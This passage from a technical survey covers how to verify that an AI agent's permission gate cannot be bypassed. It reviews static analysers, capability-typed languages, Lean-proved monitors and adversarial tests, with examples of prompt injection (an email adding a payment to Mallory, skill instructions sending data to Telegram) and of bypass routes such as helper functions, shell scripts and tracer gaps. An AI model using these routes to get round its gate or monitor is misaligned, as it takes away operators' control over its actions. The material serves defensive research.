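A check can also come too late. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loader that runs a skill's setup code before it consults the permission gate. The paper proposes that future tools should require a dominating check for every operation on a workspace, credential or skill, and that this check should tie the resource to the current user or session. The tools would then no longer accept a call to a function that merely looks like a safeguard.

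### Earlier checks of Linux and Java

Researchers have been using static analysis to look for missing authorisation checks for more than twenty years. The Linux Security Modules framework places hooks throughout the kernel, and each hook checks an operation against a security policy. If a path to a sensitive operation has no hook, the policy can't control that path.

In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) used CQUAL, a tool that adds labels to the types in a C program, to search for code paths that bypassed an authorization hook. They labelled important kernel objects as unchecked until a hook had examined them. Functions that performed controlled operations accepted only checked objects, so a missing hook appeared as a type error.

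The analysis revealed some potential vulnerabilities, and the researchers showed that an attacker could exploit one of them. The kernel looked up a file by its number and checked whether the process was allowed to perform the requested operation on it. It then passed the number, instead of the file, to a later function, which looked the number up again. By then, the number could refer to a different file. This is the same fault as reloading a payment request after checking it.

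In *CMV*, Sistla, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2008) applied the idea to the Java virtual machine, whose standard libraries had to consult a security monitor before sensitive operations. Their tool automatically checked compiled library code for complete mediation. They ran it on several thousand lines of bytecode, the instructions that the virtual machine executes, and reported that it greatly reduced the manual work required.

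The Linux kernel is also difficult to analyze because it often calls functions through pointers, so the code at the call doesn't name the function that will run. In *PeX*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2019) resolved many of these calls by using the standard interfaces through which parts of the kernel register their functions. Their tool then matched permission checks to the privileged functions they protect and examined the paths leading to those functions. It reported 36 new errors in kernel version 4.18.5, including missing and inconsistent checks, and kernel developers confirmed 14 of them.

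An agent framework that looks up a tool by name is hard to analyse for much the same reason as a kernel that calls through a pointer. The PeX result suggests that an analyser built around how a particular framework registers tools can find call-graph edges that a general analyser would miss.

### Treating the model's output as untrusted

A call graph shows which functions can run, but not which data reaches them. Taint analysis marks values from untrusted sources and follows them to the sinks. Conventional web application scanners usually treat web requests as the untrusted source. For an agent, the analysis must also treat the model's output as untrusted, because injected text may have influenced it.

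Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, present a scanner for Python agents that works in four steps:

1. It marks function parameters, data from web requests and replies from the model as untrusted.
2. It builds a graph of how values move within a function.
3. It looks for operations that may make a value safe, such as quoting text for a shell. If it finds one, it multiplies its confidence in the result by 0.2.
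4. It searches for a path from an untrusted value to a dangerous operation, such as running code, starting a program or querying a database.

The scanner gives a result a starting confidence of 0.90 inside a function that the agent offers as a tool and 0.55 elsewhere, and it hides results below 0.30. This helps keep reports short but can hide a real flaw, because the scanner treats a simple type check as making a value safer. If the code checks that a command is a string and nothing else affects the score, the confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.18 and the scanner hides the result, although the string may be as dangerous as before.

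Agent Audit also doesn't follow data from one function to another. It can examine `quick_post` by itself, but it can't trace an address the model chose in `update_site` through `refresh_cache` to the network library.

To apply taint analysis to a gate, an analyst can treat `submit` as the only operation that makes a value safe. The analysis then reports any model output that reaches a sink without passing through `submit`. But this can't replace the reachability search. If `quick_post` always sent the same message to the same address, no untrusted value would reach `requests.post`, so taint analysis would report nothing even though the request bypassed the gate.

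### What current agent tools find

Three other tools from 2026 analyse larger parts of an agent. ClawAudit, by Zhang, Li and their colleagues, contains 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 queries for CodeQL. Semgrep matches patterns in source code, and CodeQL can also follow calls and data. Many of the rules and queries look for functions that contain a dangerous operation but no matching safeguard.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a skill's written instructions and its code in one graph and looks for actions that the user's task doesn't authorise or require. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) models what a whole agent can access and where it can send data, including data that passes through files or shared variables.

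| Tool | Test set for recall | Precision | Recall | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 42 flaws in 22 samples | 87.0% | 95.2% | A credential in a Markdown file, and a background process for which it had no rule |
| ClawAudit with Semgrep | 217 OpenClaw security advisories | 12% (3 of 25 findings in current code) | 66.8% | 72 advisories |
| ClawAudit with CodeQL | The same 217 advisories | 12% (3 of 25 findings in current code) | 75.1% | 54 advisories |
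| SkillScope | 200 skills, half of them over-privileged | 94.1% | 95.0% | 5 over-privileged skills |
| ACaM | 24 annotated agents | 98.0% | 99.1% | A few capabilities, and the complete sequence of calls in 7% of planted leaks |

Precision is the share of reported results that are correct, and recall is the share of known cases that the tool finds. The figures can't be used to rank the tools, because each study counts something different. Agent Audit's total includes exposed passwords and unsafe configuration files, while ACaM's precision and recall refer to descriptions of each component, such as whether it reads a secret. None of the studies measures how reliably a tool finds every route around a gate.

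#### Agent Audit and ClawAudit

Agent Audit did much better than two general scanners on its own benchmark. Semgrep found 10 of the 42 flaws, and Bandit, a scanner for Python, found 11. Bandit's reported hits and misses add up to only 37, and using all 42 flaws would lower its recall from the reported 29.7% to 26.2%. This doesn't change the ranking, but the benchmark has only 22 samples, and the same researchers assembled it and designed Agent Audit.

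ClawAudit has a more demanding test, with rules written from 229 security advisories published before April 2026 and tested on 217 later ones. Without the new rules, Semgrep found 21.7% of the later advisories and CodeQL 13.8%. The improvement with ClawAudit's rules suggests that agent programs contain recurring mistakes that general rules don't cover. It was especially large for code that follows a file link without checking where it leads. In the full collection, Semgrep found none of the 15 such advisories with its standard rules and 13 with ClawAudit's.

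However, the scoring was generous. A tool received credit for an advisory if it reported anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw, even if it didn't report the flaw itself. A rule that produces many warnings will sometimes flag such a file for an unrelated reason.

In the 16,433 source files of OpenClaw's current code, the two versions of ClawAudit produced 3,473 and 3,756 findings outside test code. Zhang and colleagues checked 25 from each, and only three in each group matched the pattern the rule described. Even those six were not necessarily exploitable. All six came from narrow rules, and none of the sampled findings from the broad rules that produced the most warnings were correct. A team could start with the narrow rules and avoid most of the manual work.

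CodeQL did better on missing authorisation because it could sometimes recognise a safeguard in a helper function. Both versions performed poorly on incomplete lists of forbidden items, finding 37.5% and 50% of those advisories. The code that reads such a list can be correct even when the list lacks an entry, and no search of the code can detect the omission unless someone specifies what the list should contain.

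#### Instructions and hidden connections

A skill's instruction file can include steps for the agent, such as running a script or sending a report. An ordinary call graph has no edges for these steps, because the model connects the text to the action when it reads the file. Wu and colleagues add edges from the instructions to the scripts they mention, and from a script's result back to later instructions.

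One skill examined records periods of concentrated work and charts them. Its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history. A search limited to Python functions could miss these instructions.

Wu and colleagues then ran SkillScope on 68,312 public skills and classified 6,590 as over-privileged. In 5,092 of those, the excessive actions appeared only in the instructions. They estimated an accuracy of 94% from a manual check of 300 of the reported skills. For agents that use third-party skills, these results make a strong case for including instructions in the graph.

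SkillScope's accuracy depends on running skills as well as on static analysis. After finding a suspicious action, SkillScope runs the skill with and without that action, and a language model judges whether the task still succeeds. Replacing these runs with a judgement based only on the skill's contents reduced precision to 76.6% and recall to 82.0%.

SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an action depends on the user's task. But it puts this condition in the skill's instructions, so the condition works only if the model follows it. After this change, 13 of 95 over-privileged skills still performed excessive actions.

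ACaM traces connections between tools that never call each other. In one of its examples, a news tool stores an access token in a shared dictionary, and another tool sends the whole dictionary to a user-preferences server. Each function looks harmless by itself. ACaM adds the dictionary to the graph and follows the token from the news tool to the server.

Suppose the skill `update_site` can write a job file, and a separate program with network access reads that file every hour. The file then connects the skill to the network library without any call between them. An analyst who removes `submit` from a call graph will miss this route unless the graph also includes files, queues and shared variables.

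On planted leaks, ACaM scored 0.980 for reconstructing the full route, compared with 0.342 for Pysa, a taint analyser for Python, and 0.265 for Semgrep. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Pysa and Semgrep have no built-in representation of a model that chooses tools, and Semgrep ran only general community rules. Language models working without ACaM scored up to 0.903 but often left out steps in the middle of the route.

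Santra and colleagues also ran ACaM on 43 unmodified public agents. They checked by hand 123 paths involving code execution or exposed credentials and confirmed that each existed in the code. They built working demonstrations for ten serious findings and reported them to the maintainers. They used another language model to confirm about 1,800 other paths, so those counts are less certain.

ACaM uses a model to interpret facts that static analysis can't settle, but doesn't let the model overrule what the analysis has settled. Even so, between 0.5% and 2% of its answers changed when the researchers repeated the analysis. That may be acceptable in a security review, but a build check that blocks a change should give the same result each time it examines the same code, or developers will learn to rerun it until it passes.

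### What the graph can leave out

In dynamic dispatch, a program chooses which function to call while it is running. For example, a planner may look up a tool in a table by a name the model supplies. If the analyser can read the whole table, it can add a call graph edge to every tool listed there. If other code can add entries later, the graph may be incomplete.

Reflection allows a program to find functions or load modules from names it constructs at run time. It may reach almost any function in the process, unlike dynamic dispatch through a fixed table, which has a known set of targets. The simplest response is to forbid reflection in planner and skill code. The import script partly does this by forbidding `importlib`, but Python has other forms of reflection, so a linter has to check for those too.

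Third-party code can contain privileged actions that are hard to find, even when nobody meant to hide them. A library for drawing charts may download a font, and a logging library may send messages by email if its configuration tells it to. An analyser can follow these calls only if it has the library's source code and configuration. Compiled extensions usually provide neither in a form a Python tool can inspect. Unless someone has reviewed a library, a cautious analysis treats every call to it as a possible sink.

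Code that the model writes during a task is harder to check because it doesn't exist when the build check runs. A second check can examine the code before execution, but that check has the same limits and much less time. Shell access is a similar problem because the analyser can follow the program only as far as the call that starts the shell. That call therefore has to count as a privileged sink.

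The list of sinks can also be incomplete, even when every edge in the graph is correct. A team may include payments, file writes and web requests but forget that looking up a domain name also sends data to an outside server. Building the list from the operating system's services rather than the executor's functions makes such omissions less likely, but it produces more results to review because ordinary programs constantly read files and open local connections.

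How a tool reports code it can't analyse is especially important. ACaM excludes code that changes after deployment, opaque remote components and code built to defeat the analysis. When it can't resolve a construct, it records the answer as unknown instead of safe. It is less cautious about files whose names the program constructs at run time, which it assumes contain no secrets. Santra and colleagues acknowledge that ACaM can therefore miss leaks, but treating all such files as secret would produce too many false alarms.

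A large codebase can also keep an analysis from finishing. On the full OpenClaw code, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard security queries didn't finish within four hours each, including those for command injection and forged network requests. The shorter ClawAudit queries finished in minutes or less. A build script should treat a timeout as a failure, because an unfinished query doesn't show that the code is clean.

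### Finding routes and proving that none exist

A proof that no route bypasses the gate has to account for every possible route, including those nobody has encountered before, whereas a bug finder only needs to report enough real problems to be worth using. Static analysers that can support such a proof are called sound, meaning they never miss a violation of the property within the class of programs they cover.

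No analyser can determine exactly, for every program, whether a code path avoids the gate. An analyser that always finishes and never misses such a path will sometimes report one that can't occur. If it suppresses uncertain results to reduce false alarms, it may suppress a real path. Most of the tools in the table do suppress uncertain results, which is reasonable for finding bugs but means that an empty report doesn't prove that no path avoids the gate.

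High recall doesn't prove the claim that no code path avoids the gate. ClawAudit's recall figure refers to flaws that had already been disclosed, and ACaM's to properties that researchers could annotate. Even a tool that found every known case might miss a new kind of route, and an attacker needs only one. However, a single confirmed path, such as the one through `quick_post`, disproves the claim.

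A developer can make a stronger claim about a small part of the program. For the office agent, the claim might be: "In this version, no function in a skill can reach a listed sink except through `submit`. The analyser resolved every call. The skills use no reflection, native code or code loaded at run time, and they share no files or queues with privileged programs." The claim also depends on the sink list, the analyser and any library the developer has chosen to trust. If someone adds a dependency or the analyser can't resolve a call, the build should fail until a person has dealt with it.

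The restrictions on skills make it possible to show that no code path avoids the gate, because they remove the language features that the analyser can't trace. In ordinary Python, linters and reviewers have to enforce those restrictions, but a capability-safe language can build them into its rules for all code.

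## Can a language or a proof rule out bypass routes?

In ordinary Python, someone has to keep searching for helpers like `quick_post`. An object-capability language would prevent skills from containing them, because code can use a resource only if it holds a reference to it, and a skill that never received a reference to the network cannot create one.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Dennis and Van Horn, who proposed capabilities in 1966, and to later languages such as E and Joe-E, a restricted form of Java.

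### A skill that holds only the gate

Written in this style, the payment skill receives the gate as an argument:

```python
def pay_invoice(invoice, submit):
    return submit("send_payment",
                  supplier=invoice.supplier,
                  amount=invoice.amount,
                  invoice=invoice.number)
```

In an object-capability language, the parameters would show everything this function can affect. `invoice` is only data, so the function can act only through `submit`. The company could pass a version of `submit` that accepts only payment proposals, so a hostile `pay_invoice` couldn't propose a change to the website. To look for bypass routes, a reviewer would mainly need to read the start-up code that creates the skills and gives them their references.

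Python runs the same function but guarantees none of this. A skill can import a network library, inspect a function it has received to reach the data behind it, or replace a function in another module while the program is running. *Agenra* uses Python object identity to separate the agent from the monitor's internal functions, and acknowledges that this "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". Passing only `submit` still helps prevent accidental bypasses.

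Even in a true capability language, a skill might keep a capability after the task ends or pass it to other code. A compiler can prevent this if it tracks where each capability goes.

### Capabilities that the compiler tracks

Odersky and colleagues built such a system, called TACIT, for agents that act by writing code. The model writes a short program in Scala 3, the compiler checks it, and the program runs only if it passes. The type of each value records which capabilities the value can use. Two of the office agent's skills might look like this:

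```scala
def payInvoice(invoice: Invoice, gate: PaymentGate^): Result =
  gate.submit(invoice.supplier, invoice.amount, invoice.number)

val summariseInbox: List[Message] -> Digest =
  messages => digest(messages)
```

The `^` marks `gate` as a capability that the compiler tracks. The plain arrow in the type of `summariseInbox` means the function uses no capabilities. Adding a call to `gate.submit` there would change the function's type to `List[Message] ->{gate} Digest`, which doesn't match the declared type, so the program wouldn't compile.

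The compiler rejects several kinds of code:

- code that keeps a file handle after the block that was allowed to use it has ended
- type casts and reflection, which could erase the record of a value's capabilities
- calls to global functions and objects that don't follow the same rules themselves
- functions that process confidential data and can also write, print or send something

The last rule covers leaks that a sandbox can't stop. An agent may be allowed to read a contract and to contact its model provider, so sending the contract to the provider breaks no access rule. TACIT wraps the contract in a type called `Classified`, and the agent's program can process the contents only with functions that have no capabilities. The program can ask a trusted local model for a summary, but the summary stays wrapped. The user can read it, while the agent receives only a row of asterisks.

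All access to files, programs and the network goes through one library, which is the gate in this design. Some of its checks, such as whether a path lies inside the permitted folder, happen only when the program runs. The reusable part of the system is about 1,000 lines long.

### Tests of the typed design

Odersky and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 a software project with a folder of secrets. In 120 trials per model, an ordinary task came with an injected instruction, and in another 11 the user's own request was malicious. When the secrets were wrapped, neither model's output contained any of them. Without the wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in 2 of 131 trials and MiniMax in 11 of 131.

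This test measured leaks. To cover unwanted actions too, Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on AgentDojo, where only one of 1,926 attacks counted as successful. In that case the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended another, and the benchmark matched the text. The researchers compared the share of ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL's published results:

| Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro with CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro with TACIT | o4-mini-high with CaMeL | o4-mini-high with TACIT |
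|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

They call the results comparable, but with o4-mini-high TACIT completed 29 percentage points fewer workspace tasks and 21 points fewer Slack tasks.

Writing typed code did not itself seem to be the difficulty. On a customer-service benchmark, three models' task completion rates were 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with typed Scala than with ordinary tool calls, and at most 7.9% of the programs needed another attempt. On a set of programming tasks, MiniMax M2.5's score fell slightly, from 43.3% to 41.7%.

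### Where the language guarantee ends

TACIT checks only the programs that the agent sends to it. An agent that also has an ordinary shell tool can bypass the compiler, so the operator has to remove that tool. The type system also doesn't cover programs that the Scala code starts, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox.

Library authors can mark a module as safe even though it uses forbidden features, and the compiler accepts the label without checking it. The function that calls the local model counts as having no capabilities, although it contacts another service, so the operator has to ensure that the service keeps no data from one request to the next. An agent could also leak information through timing.

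The type system's core has machine-checked proofs, but the complete restricted language does not yet. TACIT also relies on an experimental Scala feature. These gaps are narrower than those in Python, where every function starts with ambient authority.

### Agenra: proofs about the gate's decisions

*Agenra* implements its decision code in Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs that a small checker can verify. Developers can therefore prove a statement about a function and run that same function in the gate.

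For each call, Python passes the request to Lean. Lean checks the request, subtracts one from the number of calls still allowed and uses up any single-use approval. Python runs the tool only after these steps. A failed call still counts, so the agent can't send a second payment by claiming that the first one failed.

| Proved about the Lean code | Trusted without proof |
|---|---|
| It charges each call to the first matching permission that has uses left. | Python translates the written policy correctly. |
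| It uses up an approval before the action can start. | Python runs exactly the call that Lean checked. |
| It can require that a named operation produced a given argument. | Each tool declares everything it does. |
| It takes a recipient's address only from the designated lookup. | The Lean compiler and runtime work correctly. |

The proofs also cover changes to a policy, which can have surprising effects. Suppose one permission allows a single payment to Bakker and the next allows a single payment to another supplier, Visser. Someone then widens the first permission to cover both suppliers. If the agent pays Visser first, that payment uses up the widened permission, so the agent can pay Visser again but can no longer pay Bakker.

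*Agenra* can certify that a change keeps every previously permitted sequence of calls. On 51 changes that its developers wrote, it certified all 21 that kept every sequence and none of the other 30. A certified change may still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two keeps every old sequence but permits a second send.

A proved gate can also enforce an incomplete policy. The developers replayed calls captured from test agents and found that *Agenra* allowed five reports whose text came from the wrong source, because the policy had no rule about the source. Their handwritten guard blocked all five. After they added the missing rule, *Agenra* blocked them too.

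The guarantee assumes that all relevant effects "pass through a modeled sink", meaning an output that the policy describes. The proofs need this assumption because they cover only the sequence of calls that reaches the Lean code, which a direct network request bypasses. In one test, a tool declared fewer effects than it had, and the monitor allowed a deletion that it had no record of. An agent framework can also break the assumption by logging a refusal and running the tool anyway.

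### Tether: proofs about observed effects

Tools need not declare their effects to Tether, which observes them instead. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, designed it for agents that run shell commands:

1. Tether runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds its outgoing network requests.
2. A tracer records the system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
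3. A monitor in Lean checks the actions against the policy.
4. Tether keeps the file changes and releases the requests if the policy allows them, and otherwise discards them.

The monitor tracks which files contain sensitive data. For example, Tether lets an agent upload a harmless report but blocks the same upload command after the agent copies a confidential inventory into the report, even if the data passed through several temporary files.

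Sistla and colleagues proved that adding a permissive rule to a policy can't override an existing refusal, and that a refused action leaves the monitor's records unchanged. For the 24-rule policy in their tests, they also proved seven statements about action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled secret never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start.

These proofs start from the translated actions, so they cannot reveal gaps in the translation. If the tracer misses a way of copying a file, the monitor applies its rules correctly to an incomplete list. Sistla and colleagues therefore tested the translation by generating sequences of file operations, carrying each out in randomly chosen ways and comparing the monitor's decision with the correct one. They also had a model attack the system in ten tasks. Attack success fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they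 fixed gaps in the tracer, such as its failure to handle hard links, which give one file several names.

On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Claude Code's automatic monitor, which uses a language model, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and stopped 9.7% of the harmless ones. However, Sistla and colleagues used benchmark runs to refine their policy, so Tether may perform worse on unfamiliar tasks.

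The scope was also limited to runs in which every action happened in the foreground and Tether could interpret it. Among the other runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other depended on the meaning of text or code, such as a malicious change to a file the agent was allowed to edit. Many others used databases or background processes, which Tether can detect and block, but it can't yet follow data through them.

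### Comparing an injected agent with an obedient one

The proofs for *Agenra* and Tether need a policy to check against. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan, monitor and trusted inputs. The reference agent's model reads untrusted text as data but never obeys instructions in it. The design is insecure if an attacker can make the real agent do something that no untrusted text could make the reference agent do.

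Dongol's main example is an agent that has to pay an invoice from an email. If the email also tells the agent to pay Mallory £1,000, the design fails the test, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. If the email only changes the payee to Mallory, the design passes, because the reference agent would also pay an invoice that named Mallory. The comparison detects only what an injection adds to the plan's existing weaknesses, so it can't replace the supplier register.

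Dongol applies the comparison to leaks, to actions, and to both together, and has a proof assistant check the verdicts. The table gives some of them for small model agents:

| Defence | Leaks | Actions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing risky tools when the agent first reads untrusted text | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| Removing them too late | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure |
| Allowing only listed arguments | Secure | Insecure | Insecure |
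| Marking untrusted text and telling the model not to obey it | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure |
| A quarantined model, without tracking what its answers contain | Insecure | Secure | Insecure |
| A quarantined model, with tracking | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| Approval of a tool | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure |
| Approval of one exact call | Secure | Secure | Secure |

Dongol assumes that the model obeys injected text whenever this suits the attacker, so "insecure" means that the defence offers no guarantee, though it may still reduce successful attacks. Most of the "secure" verdicts apply only to the small agent in the example, but the verdict for removing tools at the first untrusted read holds for every plan in Dongol's main agent language. For the verdict on exact approval, Dongol assumes that the model eventually stops obeying injected text.

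Removing the payment tool before the agent reads an invoice also prevents the agent from paying it. A list of permitted payees is less disruptive but doesn't stop a second payment to a listed supplier, so the office agent would still need its check that the invoice is unpaid.

The combined test finds a flaw that the separate tests miss. A support agent uses a quarantined model to check whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and one false claim of having been verified makes the model answer yes for every customer. The reference agent can send the same reply only if the email contains that customer's credential, so no single email works for two customers. The fix is to have the model extract the credential and ordinary code compare it with the correct one.

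Dongol uses the same method for programs that run partly inside an enclave, a region of a computer protected from the rest of the system. The reference program runs entirely inside the enclave. In every secure design, the protected code either ignores a value from outside or checks it against data that outsiders can't change, as `submit` does with the supplier register. One insecure design stores a counter outside the enclave, so an attacker can restore an old value and obtain the same one-time password twice. A gate has the same flaw if it records used permits in a file that the agent can restore to an earlier version.

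### A correct gate still has to receive every request

If someone puts `quick_post` back into the office agent after the company has proved `submit` correct, every theorem about `submit` remains true, but `quick_post` sends its request without a permission check. *Agenra* lists complete mediation among its assumptions. Dongol counts an agent's request as an effect only if the monitor allowed it, so a request that bypassed the monitor wouldn't appear in the comparison.

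Tether would intercept the request if the helper ran inside its traced environment. TACIT would reject the helper at compile time because the skill has no network capability. But neither would verify that €2,000 is the right limit or that `submit` applies it correctly.

The company could combine the two kinds of evidence by writing the skills in a capability-safe language, giving them only a reference to `submit`, and proving correct the functions in `submit` that make the decisions. It would also need a sandbox around any program that the compiler can't check. The start-up code, the executor and the sandbox settings would connect the proved parts, and the company would have to review and test them for ways around the gate unless it proved them too.

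## How can tests find routes around the gate?

A test runs the actual program, including the shell scripts, settings and framework code that a proof about `submit` leaves out, so it can reveal a route missing from a call graph. Ordinary tests rarely reveal one, because they mostly check that permitted work succeeds. To find a way around the gate, a tester has to deliberately try to make the program misbehave and then check what happened outside the agent.

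Five methods are useful for this. In the office agent, each would catch a different mistake:

| Method | Test of the office agent | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Send harmful requests straight to the gate | Give `submit` a payment to an unknown supplier | A policy that allows the payment |
| Attempt direct access | Try to reach the bank from the process that runs the skills | A missing network restriction |
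| Record effects at the sinks | Compare the payments that a fake bank receives with the permits in the log | A payment that `submit` never approved |
| Inject faults | Stop the supplier register during a payment | A gate that pays when it can't check |
| Remove one check at a time | Let `execute` accept a used permit | A test suite that never tries to reuse a permit |

### Testing as if the planner were compromised

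Putting hostile text in an email and checking whether the agent makes a bad payment tests the gate only if the model acts on the text. If the model ignores it, no bad request reaches `submit`.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes this problem in tests of OpenParallax, an open-source agent published in April. OpenParallax runs the model in a process without access to files or tools, and an execution engine in another process checks each proposed action before carrying it out. In early trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request, whether or not the engine's checks were on. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, complied with harmful requests in a brief manual test.

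*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar result from tests of two gates for tool servers. The model gpt-6.1-sol never attempted the attacker's goal in 144 sessions with planted attack text, so Liu treats the gates' blocking rate for that model as undefined. The model deepseek-v4-pro did attempt it, and the gates blocked all ten of its harmful calls.

Fokou leaves the model out of the tests. A test program sends tool calls straight to the engine's checks, as if an attacker fully controlled the planner. Fokou wrote 280 attack cases in nine categories, including disguised commands, chains of harmless-looking calls and attacks on the checks themselves. Another 50 cases were legitimate actions from normal development work.

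| Setting | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The engine applies fixed rules first, then a pattern matcher and a classifier, then a separate language model and finally, if necessary, a person. The default setting skips the classifier for seven kinds of action, including writing files, sending email and making web requests. The strictest setting uses the classifier for everything, which caused 14 of the 18 wrong refusals. The classifier had learned to recognise the text of prompt injections and mistook ordinary emails and file contents for attacks. Few developers would tolerate a tool that stops more than a third of their normal actions, and Fokou expects frequent wrong refusals to lead users to switch the protection off.

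The three attacks that succeeded under the default setting were deleting a temporary file, sending a web request to a plausible address and running a command that lists environment variables. The reviewing model classified all three as harmless. It receives only the proposed action, not the conversation or the task. Hostile text in the conversation therefore can't influence it, but it also lacks the context to assess whether an ambiguous action makes sense.

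The high scores may be weak evidence about new attacks, because they apparently come from the same cases that helped shape the rules. Early tests showed that the policy didn't cover credential files, certain system files or OpenParallax's own files. Fokou added rules for them and 17 new patterns, then reported the results for the improved version. Finding such gaps is still a good reason to run these tests.

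This method also tests only the gate's decisions. A test program that starts by calling `submit` will never find `quick_post`, a helper that doesn't call `submit`. To look for such helpers, the tester has to run code in place of the planner or a skill, with the same rights, and see what that code can reach.

### Direct access that must fail

OpenParallax runs a small test of this kind every time it starts. The process that will contain the model tries to write a file on the host, read a known host file, connect to an unauthorised address and access the engine's process. If any attempt succeeds, OpenParallax does not start, so a mistake in the sandbox settings is caught before an attacker finds it.

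For the office agent, a test in the process that runs the skills could try to:

- connect to the bank's test server and to some other outside address
- read the file that contains the bank credential
- change a page in the website's folder
- send `execute` a payment without a permit.

A test that expects an action to be blocked can pass for the wrong reason. A connection to the bank also fails if the test server is down, and the tester may conclude that the sandbox blocked it. The test should therefore also check that the same connection succeeds from the executor's process.

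Khan used a control for the same reason when testing a Linux feature that limits where a program can write. Before the main test, a program turned on the restriction with no locations allowed and confirmed that a write failed. Without this control, the main test might have passed on a computer where the restriction had no effect.

### Recording effects outside the gate

The gate's log can't reveal an action that never reached the gate, so testers need a second record made where actions take effect. For the office agent, a fake bank can record payments, a network proxy can record outgoing data, and a comparison of the disk before and after the test can reveal changed files. A short program then looks for effects without a permit:

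```python
from collections import Counter

def unmatched_effects(effects, gate_log):
    unused = Counter((entry.action, entry.target, entry.digest)
                     for entry in gate_log if entry.kind == "attempt")
    for effect in effects:
        key = (effect.action, effect.target, effect.digest)
        if unused[key]:
            unused[key] -= 1          # one permit covers one effect
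        else:
            yield effect
```

The recorder computes each digest from the data that arrived, without relying on the agent's report. The test uses a counter because a set of permitted actions would let one permit account for two identical payments.

Suppose a developer has changed the executor's `write_file` so that it starts a shell script, `publish.sh`, after each change to the website. The script copies the new page to a mirror server. A test has `update_site` change the price list, and the comparison returns one result:

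```text
http_post   mirror.example   /prices.html   no matching permit
```

The call graph search missed this route because it removes `submit` and so never reaches `write_file`. Even a search that included `write_file` would have stopped at the call that starts the shell. `submit` had approved a change to a file, but the executor also sent data to another computer.

The route is more dangerous if `publish.sh` is in the website's folder. A hostile skill could then propose a change to the script as if it were an ordinary page, and the executor would run the changed script with its own rights. Fokou acknowledges a related weakness in OpenParallax, which checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. A compromised planner could therefore request one action that writes a script and another that starts it.

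To fix the office agent, the developer moves `publish.sh` to a folder that the agent can't change and removes the script's network access. The copy to the mirror becomes a separate `http_post` proposal to `submit`. When the tester repeats the test, the comparison shows a permit for both effects. The test then stays in the suite in case someone adds another script.

A record of effects is also a better basis for judging an attack than the gate's reply or its log. In Liu's tests, one system returned no data when a caller used a withdrawn reference, but it didn't log a refusal. The attack had failed, but a tester who looked only for a logged refusal would have counted it as successful. Another system declined every approval, including the one for the legitimate write that an attack was supposed to repeat. Liu counted that result as inconclusive because the attack never started and so didn't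 test the defence.

### Pauses, retries and cancellations

The tests so far check for actions taken without permission. An action can also happen at the wrong time, for example while a person is still deciding whether to allow it.

Agent frameworks let developers pause a run for approval, cancel it or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, published in July, Khan sets out four things that an operator would reasonably expect from these controls:

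- During a pause for approval, no controlled action takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When the run resumes, no action takes effect twice.
- Once the framework reports a cancellation or timeout, nothing further takes effect.

Khan tested six open-source frameworks without using a language model. Each test was a very small workflow of ordinary functions, in which an action added an entry to a log the moment it took effect. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation. The results therefore depend on the framework alone.

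| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Action repeated on resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, in a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, in a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, in a separate thread | No |
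| CrewAI | No approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes | No, but the action took effect before the error arrived |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the pause stopped one branch of the work while a parallel action went ahead. Suppose one branch of a workflow asks a manager to approve a contract with a supplier while another branch pays the deposit. The framework pauses only the first branch, although the developer expects it to pause both. If the manager refuses the contract, the workflow will already have paid the deposit.

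Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out when this happens. All 577 parallel actions scheduled for the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions placed behind the approval did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. A LangGraph developer can therefore prevent the problem by putting every sensitive action behind its own approval, as long as nobody rearranges the workflow later.

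The other violations have different causes. LangGraph restarts a paused step from the beginning, so anything the step did before asking for approval happens again, as its documentation warns. Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks and LlamaIndex Workflows avoid this repetition by recording completed work.

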